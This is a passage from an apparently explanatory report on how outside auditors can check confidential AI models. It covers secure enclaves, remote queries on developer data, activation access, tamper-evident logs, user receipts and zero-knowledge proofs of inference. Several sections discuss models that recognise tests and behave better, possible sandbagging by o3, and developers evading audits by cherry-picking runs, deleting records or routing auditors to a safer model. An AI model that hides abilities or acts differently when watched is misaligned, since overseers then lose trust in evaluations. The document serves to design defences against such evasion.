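Enclaves still offer some protection, because stealing the questions requires modifying a server or its host software, and a developer caught doing so would lose far more than it gained from a better score. But they protect the questions by making cheating difficult and risky, and the phrase "cryptographic guarantees", which Trask and colleagues use, suggests something stronger. An auditor should assume a more determined attacker for questions about building weapons, which a hostile government might want, than for questions about delusions.

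### What the auditor cannot see

The auditor sees the model's replies but learns little about what produced them, because it cannot see the weights or the blacked-out code. A safe reply might come from the model itself or from a filter in that code that blocks certain words, and the two could behave very differently when a user phrases a request unexpectedly. The auditor also gets no signals from inside the model unless both sides agree to release them. Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but the auditor needs separate proof that the public is using the same model.

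The developer can also veto the whole test. Beers and Toner noted that in every use of OpenMined's system until then, the model's owner could refuse any question. The 2026 procedure still requires both sides to approve the code.

If the enclave releases only totals, the auditor also cannot check the scoring for mistakes. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 5% of 1,000 questions, but a software fault returns blank replies to 200 of the questions, chosen at random. An automatic grader marks the blanks as safe, finds about 40 harmful replies among the other 800, and reports a failure rate of 4%. Anyone reading the transcripts would notice the blanks within minutes, but a 4% failure rate looks normal.

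Transcripts can also show that a model reached the right answer through a shortcut the test's designers did not intend. NIST uses software to search transcripts for these shortcuts, and found that the software worked more reliably when given the intended solution. In a double-blind evaluation, such software could run inside the enclave, but someone would still have to read the cases it flagged.

AVERI's arrangement avoids this problem by giving the auditor every reply and the developer none. The developer gives up little, since an auditor would see the same replies through ordinary black-box access. Auditors should accept totals only when the replies are too dangerous to release, and even then they should ask that someone with clearance read a sample.

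### Why secrecy does not make a test valid

If the questions are kept secret, a model can't score well just because it has seen the answers, but secrecy doesn't ensure that the questions are good. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone is claiming about a system, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Secrecy helps only with the third of these, and only by ruling out memorisation.

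MLCommons acknowledges in its AILuminate documentation that a good result means the test found no critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe. Experts wrote the questions to be clear and easy to assess, so they differ from what real users type. MLCommons also warns that results vary considerably, partly because any test includes only a small selection of the endless possible questions and partly because automatic grading is unreliable on subjective matters.

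Short, clear questions would be a poor test for the delusion audit, even if the auditor kept them secret, because chatbots can behave worse after a long conversation. The audit also needs realistic long conversations, which an enclave does not supply.

A model may also recognise an unseen question as a test and behave better than usual. In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of the traditional tests, presumably from their style, which keeping the questions secret doesn't change. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, though it has an interest in this conclusion because its business is evaluating models.

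Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from criticising them. Somebody usually finds a wrong answer or an ambiguous question in a public benchmark, but only the makers of a secret benchmark, and the people they choose to show it to, can check it. An auditor can reduce this problem by having independent experts review the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing old questions after replacing them.

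A developer can also exploit chance without seeing any questions. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who reported that one leading developer had tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best result. The same trick would work in an enclave. Suppose that 27 equally safe versions each have a true failure rate of 10%, and an auditor gives each one 200 questions. The random error in each measured rate has a standard deviation of

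$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{200}} \approx 2.1 \text{ percentage points.}$$

If the errors are independent, the best of the 27 will be about two standard deviations below the true rate on average, so the developer could publish a failure rate of about 6%. The 2024 pilot gave both sides a log of every action in the project. If an auditor publishes the score with the number of runs recorded in such a log, readers can tell whether the developer made one attempt or picked the best of many.

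## Querying data and model internals that stay with the developer

In a double-blind evaluation, an auditor sees a confidential model's replies but not its internals or the developer's data, such as usage records or training documents. Structured access can let the auditor study these internals and data by sending approved queries to a model or dataset that stays with its owner.

### From product releases to audits

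*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people use a model without giving them its weights, which they could copy. The paper presented this mainly as a way to release AI products safely. GPT-3 was an early example: approved customers sent text to the model through an interface, while OpenAI kept the weights and could cut off anyone who broke its rules.

Shevlane suggested that researchers could study private models in a similar way. A researcher would write a program to analyse the model's internals, and the developer would run it and send back the results. Shevlane left open how detailed the analysis could be before the results would help someone rebuild the model.

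*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed that question as unsolved, along with the question of which kinds of audit each level of access makes possible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that academics now agree that deeper access allows closer scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can help provide that access. It also notes a gap between possible and implemented infrastructure. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access to model internals, source code and training data is still "highly limited", and developers decide who gets it.

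### How a remote query works

Suppose the delusion auditor wants to know whether a chatbot endorses delusions more often late in a conversation. With PySyft, the OpenMined software behind the double-blind trials, the auditor could find out as follows:

1. The developer supplies mock data, which here means invented conversations in the same format as the real ones.
2. The auditor writes code that classifies each reply and counts endorsements by their position in the conversation, then tests it on the mock data.
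3. The auditor submits the code and explains its purpose.
4. The developer reads the code and approves it, asks for changes or refuses.
5. The approved code runs on the real conversations, on the developer's own servers.
6. The auditor receives a table of counts but no conversations. The developer may check the table first.

*OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, compares auditing through PySyft with three older kinds of audit. If auditors take a copy of the model, it may stop matching the version in use. Requiring them to visit the company restricts who can do the audit and when. If the company builds an interface for them, it can limit them to the analyses it likes. With PySyft, auditors can submit any analysis they can write in Python, although the owner can still refuse it.

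Mock data can mislead auditors. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that when outside researchers queried LinkedIn's records, code that worked on the mock data ran into trouble on the real data, which was larger, less tidy and had many extreme values. The researchers had to send more queries to learn what the real data looked like. This could be a particular problem for the delusion audit, because the conversations that matter most to it are extreme, such as a single exchange of a million words.

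### Dailymotion's recommendations

The LinkedIn study was part of a project by the Christchurch Call and OpenMined that in 2023 let four outside researchers query records from LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion. Governments and technology companies formed the Christchurch Call after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Members promised, among other things, to review algorithms that might lead people to extremist content.

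The researchers asked whether Dailymotion's recommendation algorithms amplified suggestive videos. Dailymotion put 10 million recommendation records on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data. The real records included each video's view count, the algorithm that had recommended it, and a "suggestiveness score" that combined signs of violence and sexual content. Dailymotion staff reviewed every query by hand before it ran.

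Beers and Toner report that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Wagh and colleagues add that the main algorithm, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores, while the other two recommended only videos scoring below 0.5. They suggest that Dailymotion did this deliberately, to protect advertisers' brands or comply with regulations. The records don't include the reason for the cutoff, so an auditor would have to ask the company.

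The study also found that the top 10% of videos received 75% of the main algorithm's recommendations. Outsiders could not have measured this by watching videos on the site. But the finding about suggestive content depends on Dailymotion's own score. If the score missed some kinds of violent video, the researchers' results would miss them too. The score measures violence and sex, not extremism, so the study did not answer the question that prompted the project.

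Accounts differ on how Dailymotion protected its users' privacy. *OpenMined* describes the queries to both LinkedIn and Dailymotion as differentially private, with a privacy budget set by the data's owner. Wagh and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenMined, write that Dailymotion chose manual approval instead, although they also call one of the Dailymotion calculations differentially private. OpenDP, whose software added the noise, mentions a requirement for differential privacy only for LinkedIn. If Dailymotion relied on manual approval, its users' privacy depended on a reviewer noticing any query that revealed too much.

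Dailymotion could refuse any query, and Wagh and colleagues do not say whether it ever did. If a company answers 17 questions and refuses the three most awkward ones, readers who see only the answers may conclude that it has nothing to hide. Auditors should therefore insist on the right to publish refused questions, even if no law can force the company to answer them.

### Searching a private training set

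OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a similar demonstration with EleutherAI, an AI research group. The evaluator wanted to know whether a private training set contained information about three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and the respiratory virus RSV. These fairly harmless agents stood in for more dangerous pathogens.

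EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web pages, but some came from a non-public collection that the UK AI Safety Institute had supplied because it contained a lot of material on these agents. The evaluator wrote a keyword search, tested it on mock data and submitted it for approval. The search ranked documents by how often the keywords appeared in them, giving more weight to keywords that were rare across all the documents.

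Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returns.

| Search term | Share of all documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

The search for "RSV" returned about 60 documents, but only about seven were relevant. OpenMined thinks "subtilis" worked better because people write it in fewer ways. But the evaluator only needed to know whether the training set contained the agents at all, and the search was good enough for that.

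A search that found nothing would be harder to interpret. If the search misses each relevant document with a probability of 43%, as it did for influenza, the chance of missing ten independent documents is

$$0.43^{10} \approx 0.0002,$$

or about one in 5,000. But the misses were not independent. Many of the missed documents were about commercial products and laboratory reagents, so a training set with ten documents of that kind could easily appear to have none.

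The team could calculate precision and recall because it knew which documents were relevant, but an auditor of a real training set would not know this. OpenMined therefore recommends that auditors measure a method's accuracy independently before using it on private data. It also suggests that developers release small samples of documents so that auditors can see what went wrong.

EleutherAI could refuse to approve the code or, after inspecting the results, refuse to release a summary. It had little reason to do either in a demonstration between willing partners. But a commercial developer would have a strong reason to withhold results showing that its model had trained on dangerous material.

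### What the internals can show

Remote queries can also cover the model itself. Four kinds of access would help the delusion auditor test things that are hard to learn from the model's replies alone.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word | How close the model came to endorsing a delusion |
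| Activations | The numbers the model computes in each layer on the way to a reply | Whether false beliefs look different from true ones inside the model, even when it endorses both |
| Gradients | How much a small change to each part of the input or to the weights would change the output | Which earlier messages made an endorsement more likely |
| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further | Whether a little extra training undoes its resistance to delusions |

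With token probabilities, an auditor can calculate from a single run how likely a particular reply is, instead of sampling about 3,000 replies to catch one that occurs once in 1,000. But there may be thousands of ways to phrase the same endorsement, so the probability of one reply does not directly give the overall rate of endorsement.

To interpret activations, auditors often use a probe, which is a small classifier that turns them into a score. In the simplest kind,

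$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one token, and $w$ and $b$ come from training on labelled examples. A high score for "this belief is false" shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. To test that, the auditor can steer the model by changing the activations directly and checking whether the reply changes.

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need to be able to steer a model's activations, because models can recognise tests without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Suppose an auditor is testing whether a model endorses delusions. If the model endorses more of them when the auditor suppresses the activations associated with being tested, that would be evidence that the ordinary test understated the problem, provided that the steering had not damaged the model.

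The case for deeper access is stronger than the evidence on how much it changes an audit's findings. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Che and colleagues (2025) to argue that evaluators get more robust results with access to activations than with black-box queries alone. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, points to METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its test was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning that o3 might have performed badly on purpose. The institute concludes that METR could not have detected this without access to the model's internal reasoning. But METR's warning does not show that more access would have changed the result.

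In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, hiding a model's reasoning from the grader made the estimated rates of misaligned actions only slightly less accurate. Deeper access probably matters most when a model may be hiding an ability or behaving differently because it recognises a test, and less for counting how often a chatbot endorses delusions in ordinary conversations.

### The glass-box design

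In 2026, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposed "de facto glass-box" evaluation, a way for auditors to study a model's internals without possessing its weights. The model runs in a secure enclave. A standard instrumentation interface lets the auditor request signals from inside the model, but not its weights. Anything the auditor wants to take away goes through a controlled export process, which limits how much they could learn about the model's design.

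The proposal describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the instrumentation interface has only been designed, not yet built or tested. The proposal calls for a small pilot facility.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested part of a similar design. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the test in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*; their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclaves. The design would let auditors record activations, steer the model, calculate gradients for the input and see which of the model's specialised parts handled each token. In the test, Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs and recorded its activations with an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute.

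The enclave made GLM-5.1 about 7% slower in ordinary use and 33% slower when the recording tool was running. Normally the GPU replays a stored sequence of operations for each token, but the tool works only if the main processor sends the operations one at a time. The enclave encrypts that traffic, so sending the operations individually adds more delay.

These percentages leave out the time the recording tool itself adds. In the timings that McCann-Sayles and Verma publish, a run that took 0.445 seconds with neither the tool nor the enclave took 2.168 seconds with both, nearly five times as long. An auditor with a few hundred test conversations could probably accept that delay, but a developer could not easily run the tool on all its traffic.

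### What an export limit lets an auditor discover

The amount of data the auditor may export can matter more than speed. Take a model with 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers per token, stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. The activations for one token take up

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 = 1{,}310{,}720 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.3 \text{ MB}.$$

For 10,000 tokens, that is about 13 GB. A probe that produces one four-byte score per token needs only 40 KB, about 330,000 times less.

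| Export for 10,000 tokens | Size | What the auditor can discover |
|---|---|---|
| One average probe score | 4 bytes | How strong a known signal is overall |
| One probe score per token | 40 KB | Where in a conversation a known signal appears |
| Activations from one layer | 164 MB | Signals in that layer that nobody had thought to look for |
| Activations from all layers | 13 GB | Unexpected signals in any layer, and how they develop from one layer to the next |

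Suppose the developer limits exports to 1 MB. The auditor could export scores from 25 different probes for all 10,000 tokens, but not the full activations for even one token. The probes might test whether the model represents a belief as false, the user as upset or the conversation as a test. If the model endorses delusions because it treats these conversations as fiction, and none of the probes tests for that, the auditor will miss the cause. With the full activations, they might notice that the activations for delusional conversations resemble those for requests for stories.

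The auditor can avoid much of this problem by searching inside the enclave. A program could search all 13 GB for the pattern that best separates endorsing replies from the rest, then export just a score for each token, which also takes only 40 KB. Because the auditor wrote the test conversations, they can match the scores to the text and see what the pattern responds to. But the developer has to allow programs that search for unknown patterns, and an interface that offers only ready-made probes would prevent this.

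### Leaks and lost discoveries

Even a generous export limit can stop an auditor from copying a model's weights. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, and exporting them at 1 MB a day would take more than 380 years.

Design secrets are harder to protect because they can be very small. To choose the next token, a model typically multiplies its final list of activations, $h$, by a fixed matrix of weights, $W$:

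$$z = Wh$$

The result, $z$, contains a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. If $h$ has 8,192 numbers, the lists of scores can vary in at most 8,192 independent directions, however large the vocabulary. Anyone who collects more than 8,192 varied lists can work out the model's width. Charnock and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues (2024), who showed that token probabilities can reveal this kind of detail.

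An auditor who also had access to $h$ could solve for $W$ itself, at least approximately, because ten thousand tokens would supply enough equations. $W$ is only one of the model's many matrices, but this shows that activations can reveal weights.

A size limit would block the export of that matrix but not the model's width, which a program could calculate inside the enclave and export as the number 8,192 in two bytes. To prevent this, the developer has to check what the code computes as well as how much data it exports. Charnock and colleagues also point out that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, which no export limit can prevent.

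Checking every query protects these secrets but slows exploration, because each surprising result leads to another query that must also be checked. If each review took two working days, an evaluator with one week before a model's release would have time for two rounds of queries. They could test a hypothesis but would have little chance to follow up an unexpected result.

Developers could reduce the delay by approving types of computation in advance. They might allow any analysis of the auditor's own test conversations that exports at most one score per token, and review only requests for more. Automatic checks would still have to prevent the scores from encoding secrets such as the model's width. For open-ended searches, it seems better to follow Shevlane's other suggestion and give trusted researchers deeper access if they agree not to share details that would help someone rebuild the model.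 The developer would depend partly on the researchers' discretion, but the researchers could follow up a surprising result the same afternoon.

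## Checking that the records are complete and the model is the one in use

A private audit can produce a false finding even when the computation is correct. Suppose a chatbot encouraged a delusion in 100 of a million conversations. If the developer deletes 60 of those before a differentially private count, the auditor gets a count of about 40, with noise of ±3. If the developer loads a more cautious model into an enclave than the one it offers the public, the auditor gets an accurate score for a model the public doesn't use.

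### Half of Facebook's American users

The best-known case of incomplete records was probably an accident. Through the research consortium Social Science One, Facebook gave academics a huge dataset showing how many people saw, clicked and shared links on the site. The company protected users with differential privacy and kept the data on its own servers. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that researchers had used the dataset for about two years before learning that it covered only around half of Facebook's US users. Facebook had left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect.

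*Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error in the dataset Facebook had given researchers by comparing it with figures the company had published about its most popular posts. Facebook blamed a "technical error", Engadget reported. The comparison worked because two sets of figures about the same activity had reached the public by different routes, but a company that was deliberately hiding something could have made them agree.

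Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) measured how the error affected their own work in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. For December 2018, fake news made up 10% of clicks in the faulty dataset, 7% in the corrected one and 2.5% in a representative panel of users. Most of the remaining gap came from a rule, disclosed by Facebook, that excluded links with fewer than 100 public shares. This rule distorted the figure more than the hidden error did, but researchers could correct for it because they knew about it. Auditors can similarly allow for the exclusion of API customers from Anthropic's 2026 pilot, because Anthropic disclosed it.

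The team's main conclusion, that the dataset exaggerated the share of fake news, still held after the correction. The error had also made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence that the error was not deliberate.

Other researchers found it harder to tell what had changed. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021) found in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* that older and more conservative users were more likely to see misinformation. They warned that Facebook had updated the dataset and that they could not verify exactly how, because they had no copy of the earlier version. They later added a note that their paper described only the half of users the data covered.

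### Committing before the question is known

A cryptographic commitment would have let them detect any change. The developer publishes a short fingerprint of a file and keeps the file itself secret. In a simple version, $x$ is the file, $r$ is a secret random number, $H$ is a hash function and $\Vert$ means "joined to":

$$c = H(r \,\Vert\, x)$$

The developer cannot later produce a different file that matches $c$. Nobody else can work out $x$ from $c$, and the random number stops people from guessing a short conversation and checking whether its hash matches.

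The developer can hash each conversation in a log, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. With a million conversations, this takes 20 rounds. To prove that one conversation is in the log, the developer reveals the 20 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. At 32 bytes each, these total 640 bytes. They reveal nothing about the other conversations.

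When the developer commits to its records matters as much as the mathematics. Suppose it publishes a root every night, and in June an auditor asks whether the chatbot told people in April to stop taking their medication. The developer can no longer remove April's conversations without creating a mismatch with the published roots, and when it published them it did not know what the auditor would ask. If it had waited until June to commit, it could have deleted the damaging conversations first.

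Users must still be able to delete their own conversations. The developer can erase the text and the random number but keep the hash, so the auditor can see how many records were deleted and when. The developer would need to explain a jump in deletions just after an audit is announced.

A commitment cannot show that the log was complete when the developer committed to it. If the developer's software never recorded conversations about medication, the root of the incomplete log would look just as valid. Similarly, a commitment to a model's weights identifies a specific set of weights but does not show that the chatbot people use runs on them.

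### Checking the log against users' receipts

To test whether a log is complete, an auditor needs evidence from outside the company. The chatbot could give every user a signed receipt containing a hash of each conversation, much like the record Bicakci proposes that an enclave sign. The auditor could then collect receipts from volunteers and ask the developer to prove that each hash is in the committed log, without anyone revealing a conversation.

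If the developer has deleted a random 1% of its records, the chance that 500 independent receipts reveal at least one gap is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%.$$

The developer must not know in advance whose receipts the auditor will check, or it can keep only those users' records. Issuing receipts automatically to every user helps, because having a receipt then doesn't identify anyone as a volunteer.

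Targeted deletion is much harder to detect. If the developer deletes 60 of the 100 delusion conversations, it removes only 0.006% of the log but 60% of the evidence.

| What the developer deletes | Receipts the auditor checks | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A random 1% of a million conversations | 500, at random | 99.3% |
| 60 of the 100 delusion conversations | 500, at random | 3% |
| 60 of the 100 delusion conversations | 50,000, at random | 95% |
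| 60 of the 100 delusion conversations | 5, all from delusion conversations | 99% |

Five receipts for the kind of conversation a developer is deleting are as useful for detecting the deletion as 500 random receipts were for detecting random deletion. An auditor could look for such receipts in support groups for people harmed by chatbots. But the developer could keep every conversation whose user had complained and delete those of people who still believed what the chatbot had told them. If all 60 deleted conversations were of that kind, the auditor would have to search about 83,000 random conversations to find five of them, perhaps by running a classifier on volunteers' own devices.

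A missing record may also have an innocent cause. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that, in international agreements on AI, a failed check does not show whether someone cheated or a machine malfunctioned. If ordinary faults lose one record in 1,000, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 500 receipts will fail even when the developer is honest. The two sides could agree beforehand to investigate only if three or more fail. Ordinary faults alone would then trigger an investigation about 1.4% of the time, while deleting a further 1% of records at random would trigger one about 91% of the time.

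Receipts also can't reveal invented records. A developer could halve its apparent rate of delusions by adding a million harmless conversations that never took place. To detect this, the auditor would need to compare the number of records with an independent total, such as the usage figures the company gives its investors. Giglietto made this kind of comparison.

### Telling models apart by their replies

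A developer can also substitute the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways it could save money by doing this. It could send some requests to a smaller or older model, store the weights less precisely, skip layers, drop earlier parts of a conversation, or reduce the model's reasoning effort. It could also change the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. An auditor testing for delusions should worry particularly about dropped messages and altered instructions, because both can change how a chatbot responds to a user's beliefs even if the weights stay the same.

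The easiest test is to send the same questions through the auditor's official access and through ordinary customer accounts, then check whether the answers follow the same pattern. Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to a question 50% of the time, but every customer gets a substitute that does so 40% of the time. The auditor would need about 390 replies from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

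If only one customer request in ten goes to the substitute, the share of "yes" answers falls from 50% to 49%. The auditor then needs about 39,000 replies from each source, a hundred times as many as if every request went to the substitute. Comparing whole replies to many different questions would reduce the number needed in both cases, but rare substitution would still be much harder to detect. This is why Song considers infrequent substitution undetectable from the text alone.

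A difference in replies also does not show what caused it. The developer may have released an update, or the two routes may use different system prompts. Even the same weights can give slightly different results on different hardware.

Looking inside the model gives a much clearer answer. *TOPLOC* compresses some of the model's internal activations into a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. But checking a fingerprint requires rerunning the calculation with the model's weights, so the method suits an auditor with white-box access or a program inside an enclave better than it suits a customer.

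### Linking an audit result to the model users reach

*Attestable Audits* offers a way for users to check that they have reached the model an auditor tested. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed it around secure enclaves, in three steps:

1. If the full model is too large for the enclave, an enclave makes a compressed copy and signs a record linking the hashes of the two.
2. The developer loads the model into a fresh enclave, and the auditor loads its questions and scoring code. The enclave runs the test and signs a record linking the result to the hashes of the model, questions and code. Anyone can read this record in a public log.
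3. When a user opens a chat, another enclave checks that the model it has loaded matches the record. It signs each reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result.

An ordinary double-blind evaluation lacks the third step. With that step, a user who received a dangerous reply could prove to a regulator that the reply came from the model that had passed the audit.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. The team tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with those of an uncompressed version on a GPU without an enclave.

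| | Compressed model in the enclave | Full-precision model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to general knowledge questions | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries, out of 1 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Speed, in tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's text gives 21.7 times, which matches the cost of running the model on the same kind of processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors instead of GPUs, and GPU enclaves like the one in Pour Demain's test have since largely removed it.

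The accuracy figures point to a more lasting problem, which is that the compressed copy and the full model can behave differently. If the auditor tests the copy and users get the full model, the signed link proves only that the copy came from that model. Their toxicity rates are nearly the same, but the rates are based on only about 12 and 13 toxic replies, too few to show that compression is harmless. An auditor should insist on testing the version that users get. The signed record should also include the system prompt, any stored memories and any filters, since a hash of the weights doesn't cover them.

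Users also have to trust the maker of the enclave, and someone who extracted its signing key could forge the whole chain. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' enclaves, so that people can rely on whichever maker they trust. But this makes the weights and questions less safe, because breaking any one enclave would be enough to leak them.

### Proving a score without revealing the weights

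With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to trust a chip. Suppose a developer says that its model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Call the weights $W$, the questions $x_1$ to $x_{100}$ and the correct answers $y_1$ to $y_{100}$. The developer first publishes a commitment $C$ to the weights. After it receives the questions, it proves that it knows a $W$ and a random number $r$ that satisfy

$$C = \mathrm{Com}(W; r) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}[f(W, x_i) = y_i] = 90,$$

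where $f$ is the calculation that turns the weights and a question into an answer, and $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Because the developer has to commit first, it cannot train the model on the questions or choose a better model after seeing them.

The proof is much quicker to check than the original calculation because random checks expose errors. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. To check a claim that $AB = Z$, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers $v$ and test whether

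$$A(Bv) = Zv.$$

Multiplying a table by a list takes far less work than multiplying two tables. If the arithmetic wraps round at a prime number $p$, a wrong $Z$ passes with probability at most $1/p$, which is less than one in a billion when $p$ is near two billion. In this simple version, the verifier needs the table of weights, $A$. A zero-knowledge proof applies similar checks to committed values and disguises the numbers it reveals, so the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

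*Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) presents proofs of this kind as a way to verify claims about a model's performance and fairness. The proofs don't improve the questions, and the developer normally has to see the questions to run the model on them. Keeping questions about weapons secret would still require an enclave or a trusted party to run the model.

### Model sizes and proving times

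Early demonstrations used small models. As recently as April 2026, Bicakci considered proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. But by November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) had introduced FlashProve, which handles a model of 400 billion parameters. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described another system and compared it with FlashProve. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, an older baseline from 2024.

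| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
| Proving time | 388 seconds for one run | About 220 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Size of proof | 183 kB | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | Yes | No |

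FlashProve and Sable each ran on a single GPU. Making a proof with Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Song reports 71 to 93 times for FlashProve, against a different baseline. That is too much computation for every reply on a busy service, but not for an audit. At Sable's speed, proving the replies to 200 test conversations of 4,096 tokens each would take about five hours on one GPU and cost around $13. Long conversations are harder to prove. Sable needed 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, and a conversation of more than a million words would need far more.

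Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public, because about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of a text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Solberg points out that FlashProve would accept a reply that someone had cut short, whereas Sable checks where the reply should end. A shortened reply could mislead the delusion audit, because a chatbot might go along with a user's belief for two paragraphs and correct it in the third.

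FlashProve and Sable also prove statements about a modified model. Ordinary AI software rounds numbers in ways that depend on the hardware, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5, Sable's version picked a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. A developer that proves a safety score for the whole-number version but serves the original has substituted the model again, even if it means no harm.

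Song's system avoids this by checking the calculations the service actually performed, within a tolerance for rounding. It checks only random samples of the work. If a fraction $\sigma$ is bad, the chance of detecting this with $k$ samples is $1 - (1-\sigma)^k$, the same formula as for users' receipts. At the default settings, a developer could get away with bad computation in just under half of the work, or with substituting just under half of the tokens. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof would need about 6.6 times as much computation. So far Song has produced full proofs mainly for small models, including a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model that took about 450 seconds of GPU time.

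*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a proof in which the developer commits to every intermediate value in a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a few randomly chosen parts. The proof includes some of the model's weights, so a developer who keeps its model secret would not want to use it often.

For most audits, the choice between an enclave and a proof depends on which secrets need protecting and from whom.

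| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor has to trust | The chipmaker, the enclave's software and anyone with physical access to the machine | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |
| Can the questions stay hidden from the developer? | Yes | Not normally |
| Extra computing | About 7% in Pour Demain's test | Roughly 40 to 90 times the original work |
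| Can people check the result years later? | Yes, if the signing key has stayed secret | Yes, if the cryptography still holds |

Even a proof depends on software that could contain mistakes. Anthropic's team verified FlashProve's protocol using Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. But according to Solberg, they tested the programs that carry out the protocol without proving them correct.

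### Behaving well only for the auditor

An auditor may also study the right system at an unusual time. A study published in *Science* examined the effects of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, but other researchers later argued that its results were probably due to changes Facebook had made to the algorithm during the study. Startup Daily reports that the original team conceded the results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed the algorithm in another way, but stood by its findings. Facebook could change the algorithm while researchers were studying it, though the dispute does not establish that the company meant to influence the study.

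Volkswagen deceived emissions testers by installing software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust fumes on the road. An AI developer could similarly detect an auditor's account, or prompts that look like tests, and send those requests to a safer model.

If the developer can recognise the auditor's requests, it can send them all to a safer model, so asking more questions doesn't help. The auditor can instead test through ordinary accounts at unannounced times, but the company may not tolerate this. Facebook, for example, banned the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying misinformation on its site.

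The other defence is to make the developer commit to its behaviour before it knows what the auditor will check. The service could issue a receipt for every reply, containing hashes of the conversation and the model. The auditor would later pick receipts at random, and the developer would have to prove that the committed model had produced the corresponding replies. If each proof takes 50 times as much computation as the reply, proving one reply in 1,000 adds about 5% to the total computation. If a developer used a different model for 1% of its replies, 500 random checks would have a 99.3% chance of catching it.

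As with deleted records, a developer could defeat random checks by using the substitute only for a rare kind of conversation. The auditor would therefore need to check more of the long, emotional conversations in which delusions tend to grow, and proofs for these conversations also take the most computation. These checks would not catch a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, because its weights are the same in both situations, so every hash would match and every proof would be valid.

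## Choosing who may see the raw evidence

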